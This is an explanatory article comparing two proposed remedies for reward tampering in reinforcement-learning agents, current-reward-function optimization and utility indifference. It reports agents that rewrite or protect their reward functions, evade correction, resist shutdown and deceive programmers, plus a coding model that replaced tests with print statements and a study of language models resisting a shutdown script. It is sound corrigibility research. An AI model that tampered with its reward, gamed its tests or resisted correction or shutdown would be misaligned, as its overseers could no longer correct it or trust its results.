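# Current-reward-function optimization and utility indifference compared

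## Why an agent may tamper with its reward function or resist correction

An agent that maximizes reward may get the most reward by interfering with the mechanism that provides it, or with the people who can change that mechanism or switch the agent off. Current-reward-function optimization and utility indifference are two ways to address this problem. Researchers mostly discuss both in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act from a numerical score.

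### Agent, state, policy, reward

A robot vacuum cleaner is an example of an agent, which is something that chooses actions. The state is everything about the flat that matters for the job at a given moment, including where the dust lies, where the chairs stand and how full the battery is. At each step the robot chooses an action, the state changes, and a program inside the robot computes a number called the reward, for example one point per gram of dust collected. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the robot might meet.

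Outcomes are uncertain, so the robot compares policies by expected value, the average of the possible totals weighted by their probabilities. If the kitchen floor holds 10 grams of dust with probability 0.8 and otherwise none, cleaning it has an expected value of 8 points, which is more than the 6 points for cleaning a bedroom that is certain to hold 6 grams. A standard agent follows the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Some papers use a utility function, which scores outcomes or whole histories. The difference between reward and utility doesn't affect the arguments in this section.

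The textbook setting assumes that the designer can choose rewards so that the highest total corresponds to a clean flat. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. They distinguish the implemented reward function, which computes the robot's reward at a given time, from the intended reward function, which would reward what the designers want done. Either the owner or the robot may change the implemented function from one step to the next.

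The textbook setting also places the source of reward outside the agent's reach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with a trainer who hands fish to a bear. The theory assumes that the bear is not capable of getting at the trainer's hand.

### Three ways to score without cleaning

Suppose the robot tips over a plant pot and vacuums up the soil. The program works as written and receives accurate information about the dirt. The designers wrote a bad rule, and the robot exploits it.

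The robot might instead learn to shake its dust sensor so that the sensor registers dust that isn't there. This is input tampering, in which the robot feeds the reward function false information without changing the function itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

The robot might tamper with its reward function by rewriting the program to award 100 points an hour for nothing, or by blocking the manufacturer's wireless update to fix the plant-pot rule. Blocking the update counts as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, even though it leaves the function unchanged. The designers rely on certain conditions under which the implemented function will match the intended one, at least eventually, such as the robot leaving the source code alone and not interfering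 with updates. An agent tampers when it influences the function by breaking one of those conditions. A correction is a change to the implemented function by the people entitled to make it, and stopping one breaks the conditions just as rewriting the code does.

These distinctions are less clear than the examples suggest. Input tampering is arguably a special case of exploiting a bad reward rule, and we can identify function tampering only after deciding which part of the world counts as the reward function.

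In an experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers deliberately gave a coding language model write access to the tests that scored it, and the model replaced the checks with print statements, so the tests would pass whatever the code did. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that tampering can accumulate in agents that rewrite the software around them, because they carry their modifications from one round to the next.

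### Two opposite pressures

The vacuum cleaner expects to collect 5 grams an hour over an eight-hour day, for a total of 40 points. It could also rewrite its program to award 100 points an hour for nothing. Whether the rewrite is worth doing depends on which reward function it uses to evaluate the future, the current one or the new one.

If the robot maximizes whatever reward it will receive, the rewritten program does the scoring, so rewriting is worth 800 points, compared with 40 for not rewriting. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Their agent can replace its utility function at any step, and it values each future moment by the function it will have at that moment. Utility per step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, smaller than 1, makes later steps count for less. No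 policy can then be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). An agent that installs a function that always returns 1 reaches that maximum, whatever it does afterwards. They illustrate the result with a chess program that discovers that its text interface accepts a command to set its own utility to "return 1". Good moves then gain it nothing, and its only remaining incentive is to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

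Suppose instead that the robot scores the future by the program it has today, which gives one point per gram. If it rewrote that program to give itself 100 points an hour for nothing, it would have no reason to clean, and its expected haul would drop from 40 grams to about zero. Rewriting therefore scores worse under the current program, so the robot leaves the program alone.

The robot has just as good a reason to stop anyone else from changing the program. Suppose the owner wants to install a function that rewards quiet running, under which the robot would collect only 2 grams an hour, or 16 over the day. Measured by the current function, the robot would lose 24 points from the update, so it would do better to prevent the update by any means that loses fewer than 24 points.

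*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will tend to protect their utility functions from modification unless their designers counteract the tendency. As in the vacuum example, a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, describes a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books from a malicious arsonist and then works against everything it previously valued.

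Omohundro's talk describes both pressures. A chess robot will have some register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. If its goal is to win actual games, incrementing the register does not help, and the robot has reason to guard the goal. Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that agents guard their goals: a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, one so large that deleting unused parts frees valuable memory, and one that an agent alters in front of a rival to make a threat of retaliation credible.

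An agent may resist correction even after it learns that it was given the wrong function. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that maximizes a function U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximize another function, U\*. The agent uses U to evaluate the switch to U\*, and the switch usually rates badly under U. The agent therefore still has a reason to resist the switch and to deceive its programmers.

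Having an agent judge the future by its current reward function removes its incentive to tamper with that function but gives it an incentive to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that, in their model, the agent that safely refrains from rewriting its goal will also resist designers who try to correct a goal they got wrong.

### Shutdown

The same reasoning explains why an agent may resist shutdown. If the owner switches the robot off in the morning, it collects nothing, so it loses the full 40 points by its current reward function. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to stay on because it can't play once it is off. Soares and colleagues treat shutdown as a crude form of correction and study it as a small model of the larger problem. If being off scores higher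 than carrying on, however, the agent has reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by behaving badly enough that someone shuts it down.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent will not necessarily resist shutdown just because staying on would serve one of its goals. The agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, so the inference needs assumptions about what those goals are and how much weight each has. This is a fair objection to a forecast about AI systems in general, but it has less force for an agent that maximizes a single given function, which is the kind both remedies are for. Such an agent has a reason to resist whenever staying on would raise its score by more than resisting would lower it.

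The experimental evidence is limited. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Because the behavior changes so much with the wording, confusion over instructions seems at least as likely an explanation as protection of a goal.

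In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. They rate the evidence for both reward hacking (their category that includes tampering) and self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting results exist but have significant limitations. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, which are well behind the models now in use.

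### How to read a causal influence diagram

Much of the work on tampering uses causal influence diagrams to make precise what an agent "has reason" to do. A causal influence diagram is a graph without loops, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides.

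An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about only because it leads to more of what the agent optimizes. A variable can be an instrumental goal only if the agent can affect it and it can affect the reward. In the diagram, the variable must therefore lie on a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, from a decision to a reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that no test based only on the graph can do better for diagrams with one decision. If the path is missing, no system that fits the diagram has the instrumental goal, but at least one does if the path is present.

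They work through an algorithm that chooses posts for a user and gets its reward from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks in turn:

posts → changed opinions → clicks

The user's changed opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, so the algorithm may have reason to shape them. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions and make the next click easier to predict. The user's original opinions also influence clicks, but no arrow runs from the posts to them, so the algorithm cannot target them.

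If the algorithm is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward. The algorithm then has no reason to manipulate those opinions, but it still has a reason to pick posts the user would like. The model must predict what the user would have clicked before the posts influenced them. If its predictions reflect the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, the incentive to manipulate returns.

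An arrow in the diagram means only that one thing may affect another. Opinions might have no effect on clicks, and the diagram would look the same. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but never prove that one exists. It also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is or show side effects. For example, the vacuum cleaner may scratch the floor on every run even though the scratches bring it no reward.

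Both pressures from the vacuum example appear as paths. For the robot that maximizes whatever reward it will get, the path is:

action → tomorrow's reward function → tomorrow's reward

For the robot that judges by today's function, it is longer:

action → tomorrow's reward function → tomorrow's action → tomorrow's dust → reward by today's function

### Two remedies

Designers could try to isolate or encrypt the reward function. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defenses to hold indefinitely as agents grow more capable, and prefer to remove the agent's incentive to tamper. The larger aim is corrigibility. A corrigible agent cooperates with correction and shutdown, and does not manipulate the people who decide whether to correct it or shut it down.

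Under current-reward-function optimization, the agent ranks predicted futures at each step by the reward function it has at that step. It therefore gains nothing by changing the function to give higher rewards later. Whether it also tries to stop its owner from changing the function depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

Utility indifference adjusts an agent's utility so that it expects the same value whether or not a chosen event happens. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) first illustrated the method with an AI wired to explosives. The adjustment works as a compensatory reward, equal to the value expected without the event minus the value expected with it. For the vacuum cleaner, this reward is 24 points for the quiet update and 40 for the shutdown.

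The main points of comparison between current-reward-function optimization and utility indifference are when they lead to the same choices, how each handles shutdown and correction, how each fails, and how close each comes to corrigibility.

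## Current-reward-function optimization: judging the future by today's function

Under current-reward-function optimization (current-RF optimization), the vacuum cleaner's present program scores the future, so the robot can't gain 800 points by rewriting that program. At each step, the agent predicts how the world would develop under each possible plan, scores each prediction with its current reward function, and takes the first action of the best plan. It repeats this process at the next step with whatever reward function it has then.

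### The formula

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues express the design as a change to a single index. They split the implemented reward function into a fixed formula R and a set of adjustable parameters Θ (theta). For the vacuum cleaner, R might add up points for dust and quiet, and Θ would hold the number of points for each gram of dust and each silent minute. Changing the reward function means changing Θ. Sₜ stands for the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ for the parameters in force at that step.

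Suppose the agent is at step k and the run ends at step m. A standard agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

and a current-RF agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Both sums run over steps k + 1 to m. The standard agent's sum may use a different reward function for each step, and the agent's earlier actions may have influenced that function. The current-RF agent's sum uses the reward function from step k for every step.

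In the causal influence diagram, the standard agent had a reason to tamper because a path led from its action, through the next step's reward function, to the next step's reward. The new formula removes the last arrow on that path by scoring step 2 with the function from step 1. The agent can't alter the step 1 function, even though doing so might raise its reward, because that function was set before the agent chose its first action. The diagram therefore has no arrow from the action to that function. The agent can still raise its reward by changing the state of the floor, as the designers intend.

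Everitt and colleagues' main argument for this protection is that, unlike isolation or encryption, it doesn't weaken as agents improve. The design also requires little. The agent must be able to query its reward function by feeding it an imagined state and reading off the score. It doesn't need to know which part of the world counts as the reward function, since only the people analyzing it need that distinction. The designers don't have to write a penalty for self-modification either. Everitt and colleagues had already explained in 2016 that they would rather avoid one because some modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that speeds up the program while leaving its behavior essentially the same, and a rule that allowed only those would be hard to write.

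### From the Gödel machine to a named design

Everitt and colleagues think the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem. *Gödel Machines*, which first appeared as a technical report in 2003, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that defines success. The program starts with a searcher that works through possible proofs and with axioms describing its hardware, initial code and utility function. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is useful and that continuing to search for another would not be better. Because the present utility function defines "useful", a rewrite that made success trivially easy would normally fail the test. But the program may even destroy its own proof searcher if it can prove that this is the best thing to do, as Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), a retrospective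 on 75 years of AI.

Daniel Dewey proposed a related design, observation-utility maximization, in *Learning What to Value* (2011). The agent has no external reward signal and applies a utility function to its own record of actions and observations. A version that learns uses a pool of possible utility functions and adjusts the probability of each as evidence comes in.

Current-RF optimization corresponds to what Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of agency, later called an observation-utility agent. Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. The observation-utility agent solves the easy problem, in which an agent alters the function that evaluates outcomes. In the hard problem, the agent influences the human feedback that shapes the function.

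Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied agents that can change their own code. They modeled these agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no computer can run, and asked which of them would accept an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can have a larger reward than it could get in any other way, but it must first make itself incapable of anything except some default action. A utility maximizer accepts, because it will change any part of itself, including its code, if the result scores well enough by the function it has now.

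*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) mainly addresses input tampering. Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations. The agent might still replace its utility function with one that was easier to fool, but Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, it would not.

In the proof, the agent's policy chooses both the next action and the policy that will make the following choice, and it judges both by the present utility function. Suppose the agent would do strictly better by switching to a different policy. Then in some later situation the new policy would achieve more than the old one. But in that situation the old policy would choose the best available combination of action and successor, and the new policy could only choose from the same combinations. The new policy therefore can't do better, so the agent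 has no reason to switch.

The proof requires the agent to discount the future at a constant rate and the environment to be unable to read or write the agent's program. It also requires the agent to modify itself only for a strict improvement, so it stays as it is when options tie.

Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that this last condition makes the result weaker than it looks. An agent that stays as it is in every tie will leave its program alone even if it doesn't know that changing the program would change its behavior. Hibbard's result therefore holds for oblivious agents too, and it shows only that at least one optimal policy is safe. Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent predicts how it would act after each modification and scores the outcome by its present function, all its optimal policies are safe, however it breaks ties. Such an agent may still modify itself,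 but only into versions that keep choosing the best actions by the original function. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches, and a modified version might act badly in others.

They called an agent that makes these predictions "realistic". Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis used the name "simulation optimization" for the general design. The reward-tampering paper, first released in 2019 and revised in 2021, introduced the name "current-RF optimization".

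### Two ways to predict one's own later actions

A current-RF agent scores a plan with one function, but it may act on several functions during a run. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks into a goal area because its function rewards rocks. Someone then changes the function to reward diamonds, and the agent pushes the rocks out again to make room. They call such self-contradictory behavior time-inconsistent.

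The formula specifies only how the agent scores the states it predicts, so an agent that plans ahead must also make an assumption about which reward function its later actions will follow. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of the design that differ in this assumption.

A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) assumes that each later action will follow whatever reward function it has at that point. To plan on this basis, it reasons backwards from the end of the run:

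1. It begins with the last decision. For every state it might be in and every reward function it might have by then, it works out which action that function would favor.
2. It moves back one decision. For every state and reward function, it predicts where each action would lead, including any change to the reward function, and fills in the last action from the results of step 1. It scores each outcome with the reward function that belongs to the decision it is working on.
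3. It repeats this until it reaches the present, where it knows its state and its reward function, and takes the action that scores highest.

An agent that optimizes its current reward function reasons like a player in a game against others. It treats itself at each later step as a separate player, who may have different aims and whose moves it can influence by influencing those aims.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions would serve its current reward function. For each policy, it predicts the states that would follow if it kept to that policy until the end of the run, and adds up the rewards those states would earn under the current function. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest expected total. It doesn't need to predict future reward functions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same method in 2016 to make agents safe to interrupt.

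The vacuum cleaner, which collects 5 grams an hour now and would collect 2 under the owner's quiet function, can illustrate the difference. Suppose that blocking the update would cost the robot an hour of cleaning, while rewriting its own program would take no time. Each kind of agent would expect the following number of points:

| | Nothing changes | The robot awards itself 100 points an hour for nothing | The robot lets the owner install the quiet function | The robot blocks the quiet function |
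|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 40 | 800 | Depends on what the quiet function pays | 35 |
| TI-considering agent | 40 | 0 | 16 | 35 |
| TI-ignoring agent | 40 | 40 | 40 | 35 |

The TI-considering robot protects its current reward function from both changes, so it leaves its own program alone and gives up an hour of cleaning to block the owner's update. The TI-ignoring robot expects no gain or loss from either change. It would lose 5 points by blocking the update, so it lets the owner go ahead. It then follows the quiet function and collects 16 grams.

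The TI-ignoring robot may accurately predict that the quiet update will leave it with 16 grams. It still scores the update at 40 because its objective doesn't use that prediction. Everitt and colleagues noted this possibility in 2016, when they called agents that score plans this way "ignorant".

At the time they treated the indifference as a defect. They proved that self-modification makes no difference to the value an ignorant agent expects, and warned that such an agent might therefore damage itself by accident. In the table's free-points column, for example, the TI-ignoring robot expects 40 points whether or not it ruins its program. The 2021 paper treats the same indifference as useful, because an agent that doesn't care what its future reward function is has no reason to stop its owner from changing it.

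### What the diagrams rule out

Everitt and colleagues make a formal claim about each version. For the TI-considering agent, the longer of the two paths from the vacuum example remains, so the agent may have reason to influence its later function to steer its own later actions. The surest way to steer them is to keep the function as it is. They conclude that the agent would use its influence only for that purpose, given three assumptions that exclude other reasons for wanting a different function.

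- The reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Nobody inspects the vacuum cleaner's program, for example, and treats the robot differently because of what it contains.
- Rewards are state-based. The reward for a step depends on the state of the world at that step, and the reward function in force at that step makes no difference to it. A function that paid a bonus for being left in place would break this assumption.
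- The reward function is uninformative about state transitions. Once the agent knows the present state and its own action, knowing its reward functions does not help it predict the next state. If the agent is also unsure how the world works, its reward functions must be unrelated to the facts it doesn't know.

According to Claim 2 in the paper, under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The function counts as preserved even if it changes, as long as every policy that is best by the later function is also best by the present one. The vacuum cleaner could accept an update that doubled all its rewards, because it would go on cleaning exactly as before.

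By Claim 3, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the function is private and state-based. In this agent's diagram, the later action follows today's function, so the arrow from the later function to the later action disappears, leaving no path through the later function. The agent therefore has no reason to rewrite the function or protect it. It also has no reason to sway the people whose feedback trains the function, which Demski calls the hard problem. The claim doesn't need the third assumption because the agent plans as if it would never look at its later reward functions, so it has no use for any information in them.

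In 2016 Everitt and colleagues had grouped the three assumptions as "modification independence". Stating them separately shows that the TI-ignoring agent needs only two. Everitt and colleagues concede that in many settings the assumptions will hold only in part.

Like any result derived from a causal influence diagram, Claim 3 doesn't rule out side effects, so a TI-ignoring agent may still change its reward function by accident. Both claims are about the objective the designers give the agent. Everitt and colleagues set aside the question of whether training would produce a system that pursues it.

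### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the designs in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of square tiles. The agent moves from tile to tile and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want it to bring diamonds to a goal area and keep rocks out.

Two parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks, determine the reward. Each is either +1 or −1, and at every step the agent receives

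(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter has its own tile in the grid, and the agent flips the parameter between +1 and −1 by standing on that tile. Another tile represents the user, and when the agent visits it, the diamond parameter becomes +1 and the rock parameter −1, as the designers intend. The run begins with a mistaken reward function that rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The agent counts as tampering if it walks around the user's tile or visits the parameter tiles.

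A standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. One rock and one diamond in the goal area earn it 2 points per step, but they are worth nothing under the intended function because the rock cancels out the diamond.

A TI-considering agent judges every plan by the initial function, under which rocks are good and diamonds are bad. If it visited the user and had its function corrected, or set the diamond parameter to +1 itself, its later actions would follow the changed function and it would collect diamonds, each of which the initial function counts as a loss. The agent therefore avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks for the rest of the run. Evading the correction is a form of tampering, even though the agent never rewrites its reward function. By the intended function it does even worse than the standard agent, since one rock in the goal area with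 no diamond to offset it scores −1 a step.

A TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks. The user's tile is next to the starting position, on the direct path to the rocks and diamonds. The agent plans as if it would go on gathering rocks whether or not it crosses that tile, so it has no reason to take extra steps to avoid it. For the same reason, it never goes out of its way to visit the parameter tiles. It walks across the user's tile and receives the corrected function. From the next step on, it scores its plans by that function and gathers diamonds.

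The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of where the user is standing. It has no reason to avoid the user or look for them, so if the user's tile were in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks for the whole run and never learn of the mistake.

Everitt and colleagues derived these three outcomes by reasoning about optimal agents. The gridworld also exists as a program, and they call experiments with learning agents an important next step.

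### Choosing between the versions

Everitt and colleagues recommend choosing between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents based on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Suppose a power surge could scramble the point values stored in the vacuum cleaner. A TI-considering robot has reason to unplug itself before a thunderstorm, while a TI-ignoring robot would not give up any cleaning time to do so. The TI-considering robot would be just as careful to avoid its owner's updates.

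Openness to change seems the more valuable property for an agent whose first reward function is probably wrong in some respect. But the TI-ignoring agent has no more reason to stop a stranger from installing a new function than to stop its owner, so its designers need another way to control who can make changes.

The TI-ignoring version can also be simpler to program, since the agent doesn't have to reason backwards through its later decisions or predict how its reward function will change. But its objective depends on what would happen if the agent kept serving today's function, and once the function has changed, the agent's experience no longer shows this. Everitt and colleagues warn that this may limit the training methods designers can use.

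They also suggest that some standard learning algorithms already behave like one version or the other. SARSA, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates an action's value partly from the action the agent takes next. If a new reward function changes how the agent acts, that change affects the estimate, so some variants of SARSA may be TI-considering by nature. Q-learning, another common algorithm, assumes the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it really does, so it may be TI-ignoring by nature. If this is right, developers who pick one of these algorithms for speed or convenience may also be unintentionally deciding whether their agent has reason to resist correction.

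Both versions belong to a wider family of methods against tampering. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that uses the same gridworld, notes that these methods differ in whether they rely on variables the agent has already observed or on hidden ones. Current-RF optimization relies on an observed variable, the current reward function. Other methods have the agent optimize something it can't observe or influence, such as what the user really wants, and treat the user's corrections as evidence about it. Such an agent can prepare for a correction before it arrives, which a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to do. However, Everitt and colleagues expect hidden variables to be harder to specify and to require more computation, while agents that rely on current variables have to deal with time-inconsistency.

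## Utility indifference: paying the agent the difference a change would make

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list utility indifference as the first algorithm proposed for making agents corrigible. The method can make an agent indifferent to an event in the outside world, such as an explosion, or to a change in its own reward function. Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the method for outside events in 2010 and later extended it to reward function changes.

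### The detonator

In the 2010 report, Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives its makers don't fully understand. They hope it will cooperate, but in case it doesn't, someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator. A capable AI will take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defects. Armstrong expects this to be only a slight extra difficulty for a very intelligent system.

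Suppose the AI gets 100 points for taking over and nothing if it fails or is blown up. If it simply defects, it has a 1 percent chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the explosives. If it first deals with the person at the detonator, the plan is more complicated and that chance rises to 2 percent. An ordinary AI expects 98 points from the complicated plan and almost nothing from the simple one, because the person would set off the explosives. But if the AI values being blown up exactly as much as taking over, the simple plan is worth 99 points and the complicated one 98, so it leaves the detonator alone and the explosives destroy it.

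Indifference doesn't discourage the AI from defecting. It only removes the reason to disable the safeguard first.

The designers could try to set the two utilities equal by hand, but they would need to know what defection is worth to the AI. If they knew that, they could make defection worthless and wouldn't need the explosives. Armstrong wanted a method for utility functions that are too complicated for people to understand. The designers must be able to read and change the function, but they don't have to predict what it will lead the AI to do.

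In the comments on Armstrong's blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one commenter objected that anyone who knows the utility function can just check whether it prefers the right outcomes. Armstrong answered that knowing what a function is is completely different from working out whether we will like its results. Another commenter pointed out that the AI would still avoid alarming the person at the detonator, who might know other ways to stop it. It could behave well until it was strong enough to survive every countermeasure except the explosives. Armstrong agreed that the example wasn't ideal. The method makes an AI indifferent only to the event its designers choose, so the AI still has reason to defeat other safeguards.

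### Building the indifferent utility function

Let X be an event with two possible outcomes. If X = 1, the explosives go off, and if X = 0, they don't. A world is one complete way that history could go, from beginning to end, and the original utility function u gives each world a number. Armstrong constructs a new function v as follows:

1. Worlds in which X never comes up keep their original utility.
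2. The remaining worlds go into groups, so that all the worlds in a group have the same history up to X. Each group E has two parts, E₁ with the worlds where X = 1 and E₀ with the worlds where X = 0.
3. Worlds in E₀ keep their original utility.
4. For each world in E₁, v equals the original utility minus the expected utility of E₁ plus the expected utility of E₀.

If U(E₁) stands for the utility the agent would expect if it knew that the real world was somewhere in E₁, the last step is

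v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) for every world ω in E₁

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner may switch it off in the morning. If it stays on, it will collect either 44 or 36 grams, with equal probability, so U(E₀) is 40. If the owner switches it off, it collects nothing, so U(E₁) is 0. The new function gives every switched-off world 0 − 0 + 40 = 40 points.

The proof of indifference takes three lines. U′ is the expected utility under the new function v.

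U′(E₁) = the expected value, over E₁, of u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

U′(E₁) = U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

U′(E₁) = U(E₀) = U′(E₀)

The second line follows because the expected value of u over E₁ is U(E₁) by definition, and the two corrections are the same for every world in the group. The third line follows because v and u agree on E₀.

If p is the probability that X = 1, the whole group is worth p × U′(E₁) + (1 − p) × U′(E₀), which equals U(E₀) for any p. Armstrong concludes that the agent's decisions before X don't depend on p. The designers can therefore make p almost 1, so that the explosives nearly always work, and the AI will still plan as if they never work. If the designers instead adjusted the worlds without an explosion to match the worlds with one, the AI would plan as if the explosives always worked.

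Applying one correction to all the worlds where X = 1 would be simpler, but it fails, as Armstrong explains in his replies to the blog post. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that a backup copy of it exists. It values a world at 2 if it survives or has a backup, and at 0 if it blows up without one. Worlds with an explosion are worth 1 on average and worlds without one are worth 2, so the scheme adds 1 to every world with an explosion. If the AI discovers that it has no backup, it compares 1 for an explosion with 2 for no explosion, and again has a reason to interfere. Grouping worlds by their history before X gives each case its own correction, 0 with a backup and 2 without. Nothing the AI learns before X can then make it favor either outcome, because any evidence that rules out one world in a group rules out the whole group.

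### Why Armstrong wanted a quantum measurement

Armstrong preferred X to be something like a quantum measurement placed between the detonator and the explosives, because the probability p of a quantum outcome stays constant whatever the AI learns or does. The person's decision to press the detonator would be a poor choice for X, since the AI could predict or influence it.

A commenter on the blog post objected that an agent that doesn't mind being killed could buy a lottery ticket and arrange its own death if it loses. In nearly every world where it survives, it has won. If the compensation for dying equals the value of surviving, the agent would seem to get the value of a win either way. In the commenter's example, a player loses 1 point with probability 99 percent and gains 99 points with probability 1 percent. An ordinary player expects to break even, but the plan seems to be worth 99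 points to the agent.

Armstrong replied that the agent can arrange for someone to press the detonator but can't control the result of the measurement. By the time the measurement happens, the agent has already lost the lottery, whatever the outcome of X. The compensation therefore equals the value of surviving with a losing ticket, which is −1. The plan is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, the same as not playing. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

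Armstrong's other reason for using a quantum measurement is to avoid division by zero. To find U(E₀), the agent adds up the utilities of the worlds in E₀, weighted by their probabilities, and divides by the total probability of E₀. If the agent became certain before X that the explosives would work, it would have to divide zero by zero. A quantum measurement prevents this because it always leaves some chance of the other outcome.

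Utility indifference changes only what the AI values, so the AI can still know that the explosives are likely to destroy it. Designers could produce similar behavior by making the AI believe that the explosives will never go off. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives two reasons against this. "The button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and giving false beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects.

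The construction could also help keep an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, from wording its answers to manipulate readers. Armstrong suggests sending each answer through a random process with a tiny chance of erasing it, and making the oracle value worlds where people read the answer the same as worlds where it was erased. The oracle would then answer as if nobody would ever read its answers.

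Sorting worlds into groups is the hard part in practice. People couldn't do it for a realistic AI, so the AI would have to, which Armstrong considered potentially dangerous. But the AI can start with rough groups and split them later without invalidating its earlier calculations, provided X is independent of everything before it. People with a simplified version of the utility function could also check that the two outcomes of X have equal expected value in any group they can identify. Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to keep the adjustment in most cases, but warned that it might not.

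### From an event to a change of goal

The 2015 paper extends the method to agents that learn their values from people. These agents have a reason to influence what they learn, for example by asking leading questions or approaching people when they are tired.

Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent that is unsure whether cakes or deaths are valuable. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is valuable. Suppose it judges its later actions by its present values, which give the two possibilities equal weight. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or causing three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking therefore has an expected value of 1, while not asking leads it to cause three deaths, for a value of 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. A TI-considering agent avoids correction for the same reason.

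Armstrong's solution is to compensate the agent for the change. When a signal tells it to replace its utility function u with v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | the change goes through) + E(u | the change fails)

plus a constant left over from any earlier changes. E stands for expected value. The first correction removes whatever the agent expects to gain from its new goal, and the second gives it what it would have expected under the old one. As with the explosives, the signal passes through a random event that has a tiny chance of blocking the change permanently, so the agent can always calculate the second expectation.

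The agent's expected utility therefore stays constant through the change. *Learning values versus indifference* notes that this leaves the agent with no incentive to manipulate the process that sets its goals, but also none to preserve it. Likewise, the agent has no incentive to manipulate or preserve an off button, and Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials.

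### Corrective rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, adapt this idea to agents that maximize reward. Their agent follows a reward function R up to step t and a different function R′ afterwards. Just after the change, it receives a single extra payment, which they call a corrective reward:

C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

V\*(R) is the highest total the agent could expect under R, continuing from its actual history. V(R′) is the total it expects under R′ from the same history, given how it will actually behave. Each reward function scores a complete history, so both totals include what happened before the change. The calculation must use the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong, because the compensation has to match what the agent expects.

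If the robot vacuum cleaner expects the quiet function to award it 16 points over the day, the correct payment for the quiet update is 40 − 16 = 24 points. If it expects 80 points, the payment is 40 − 80 = −40 points, which cancels its reason to seek the update.

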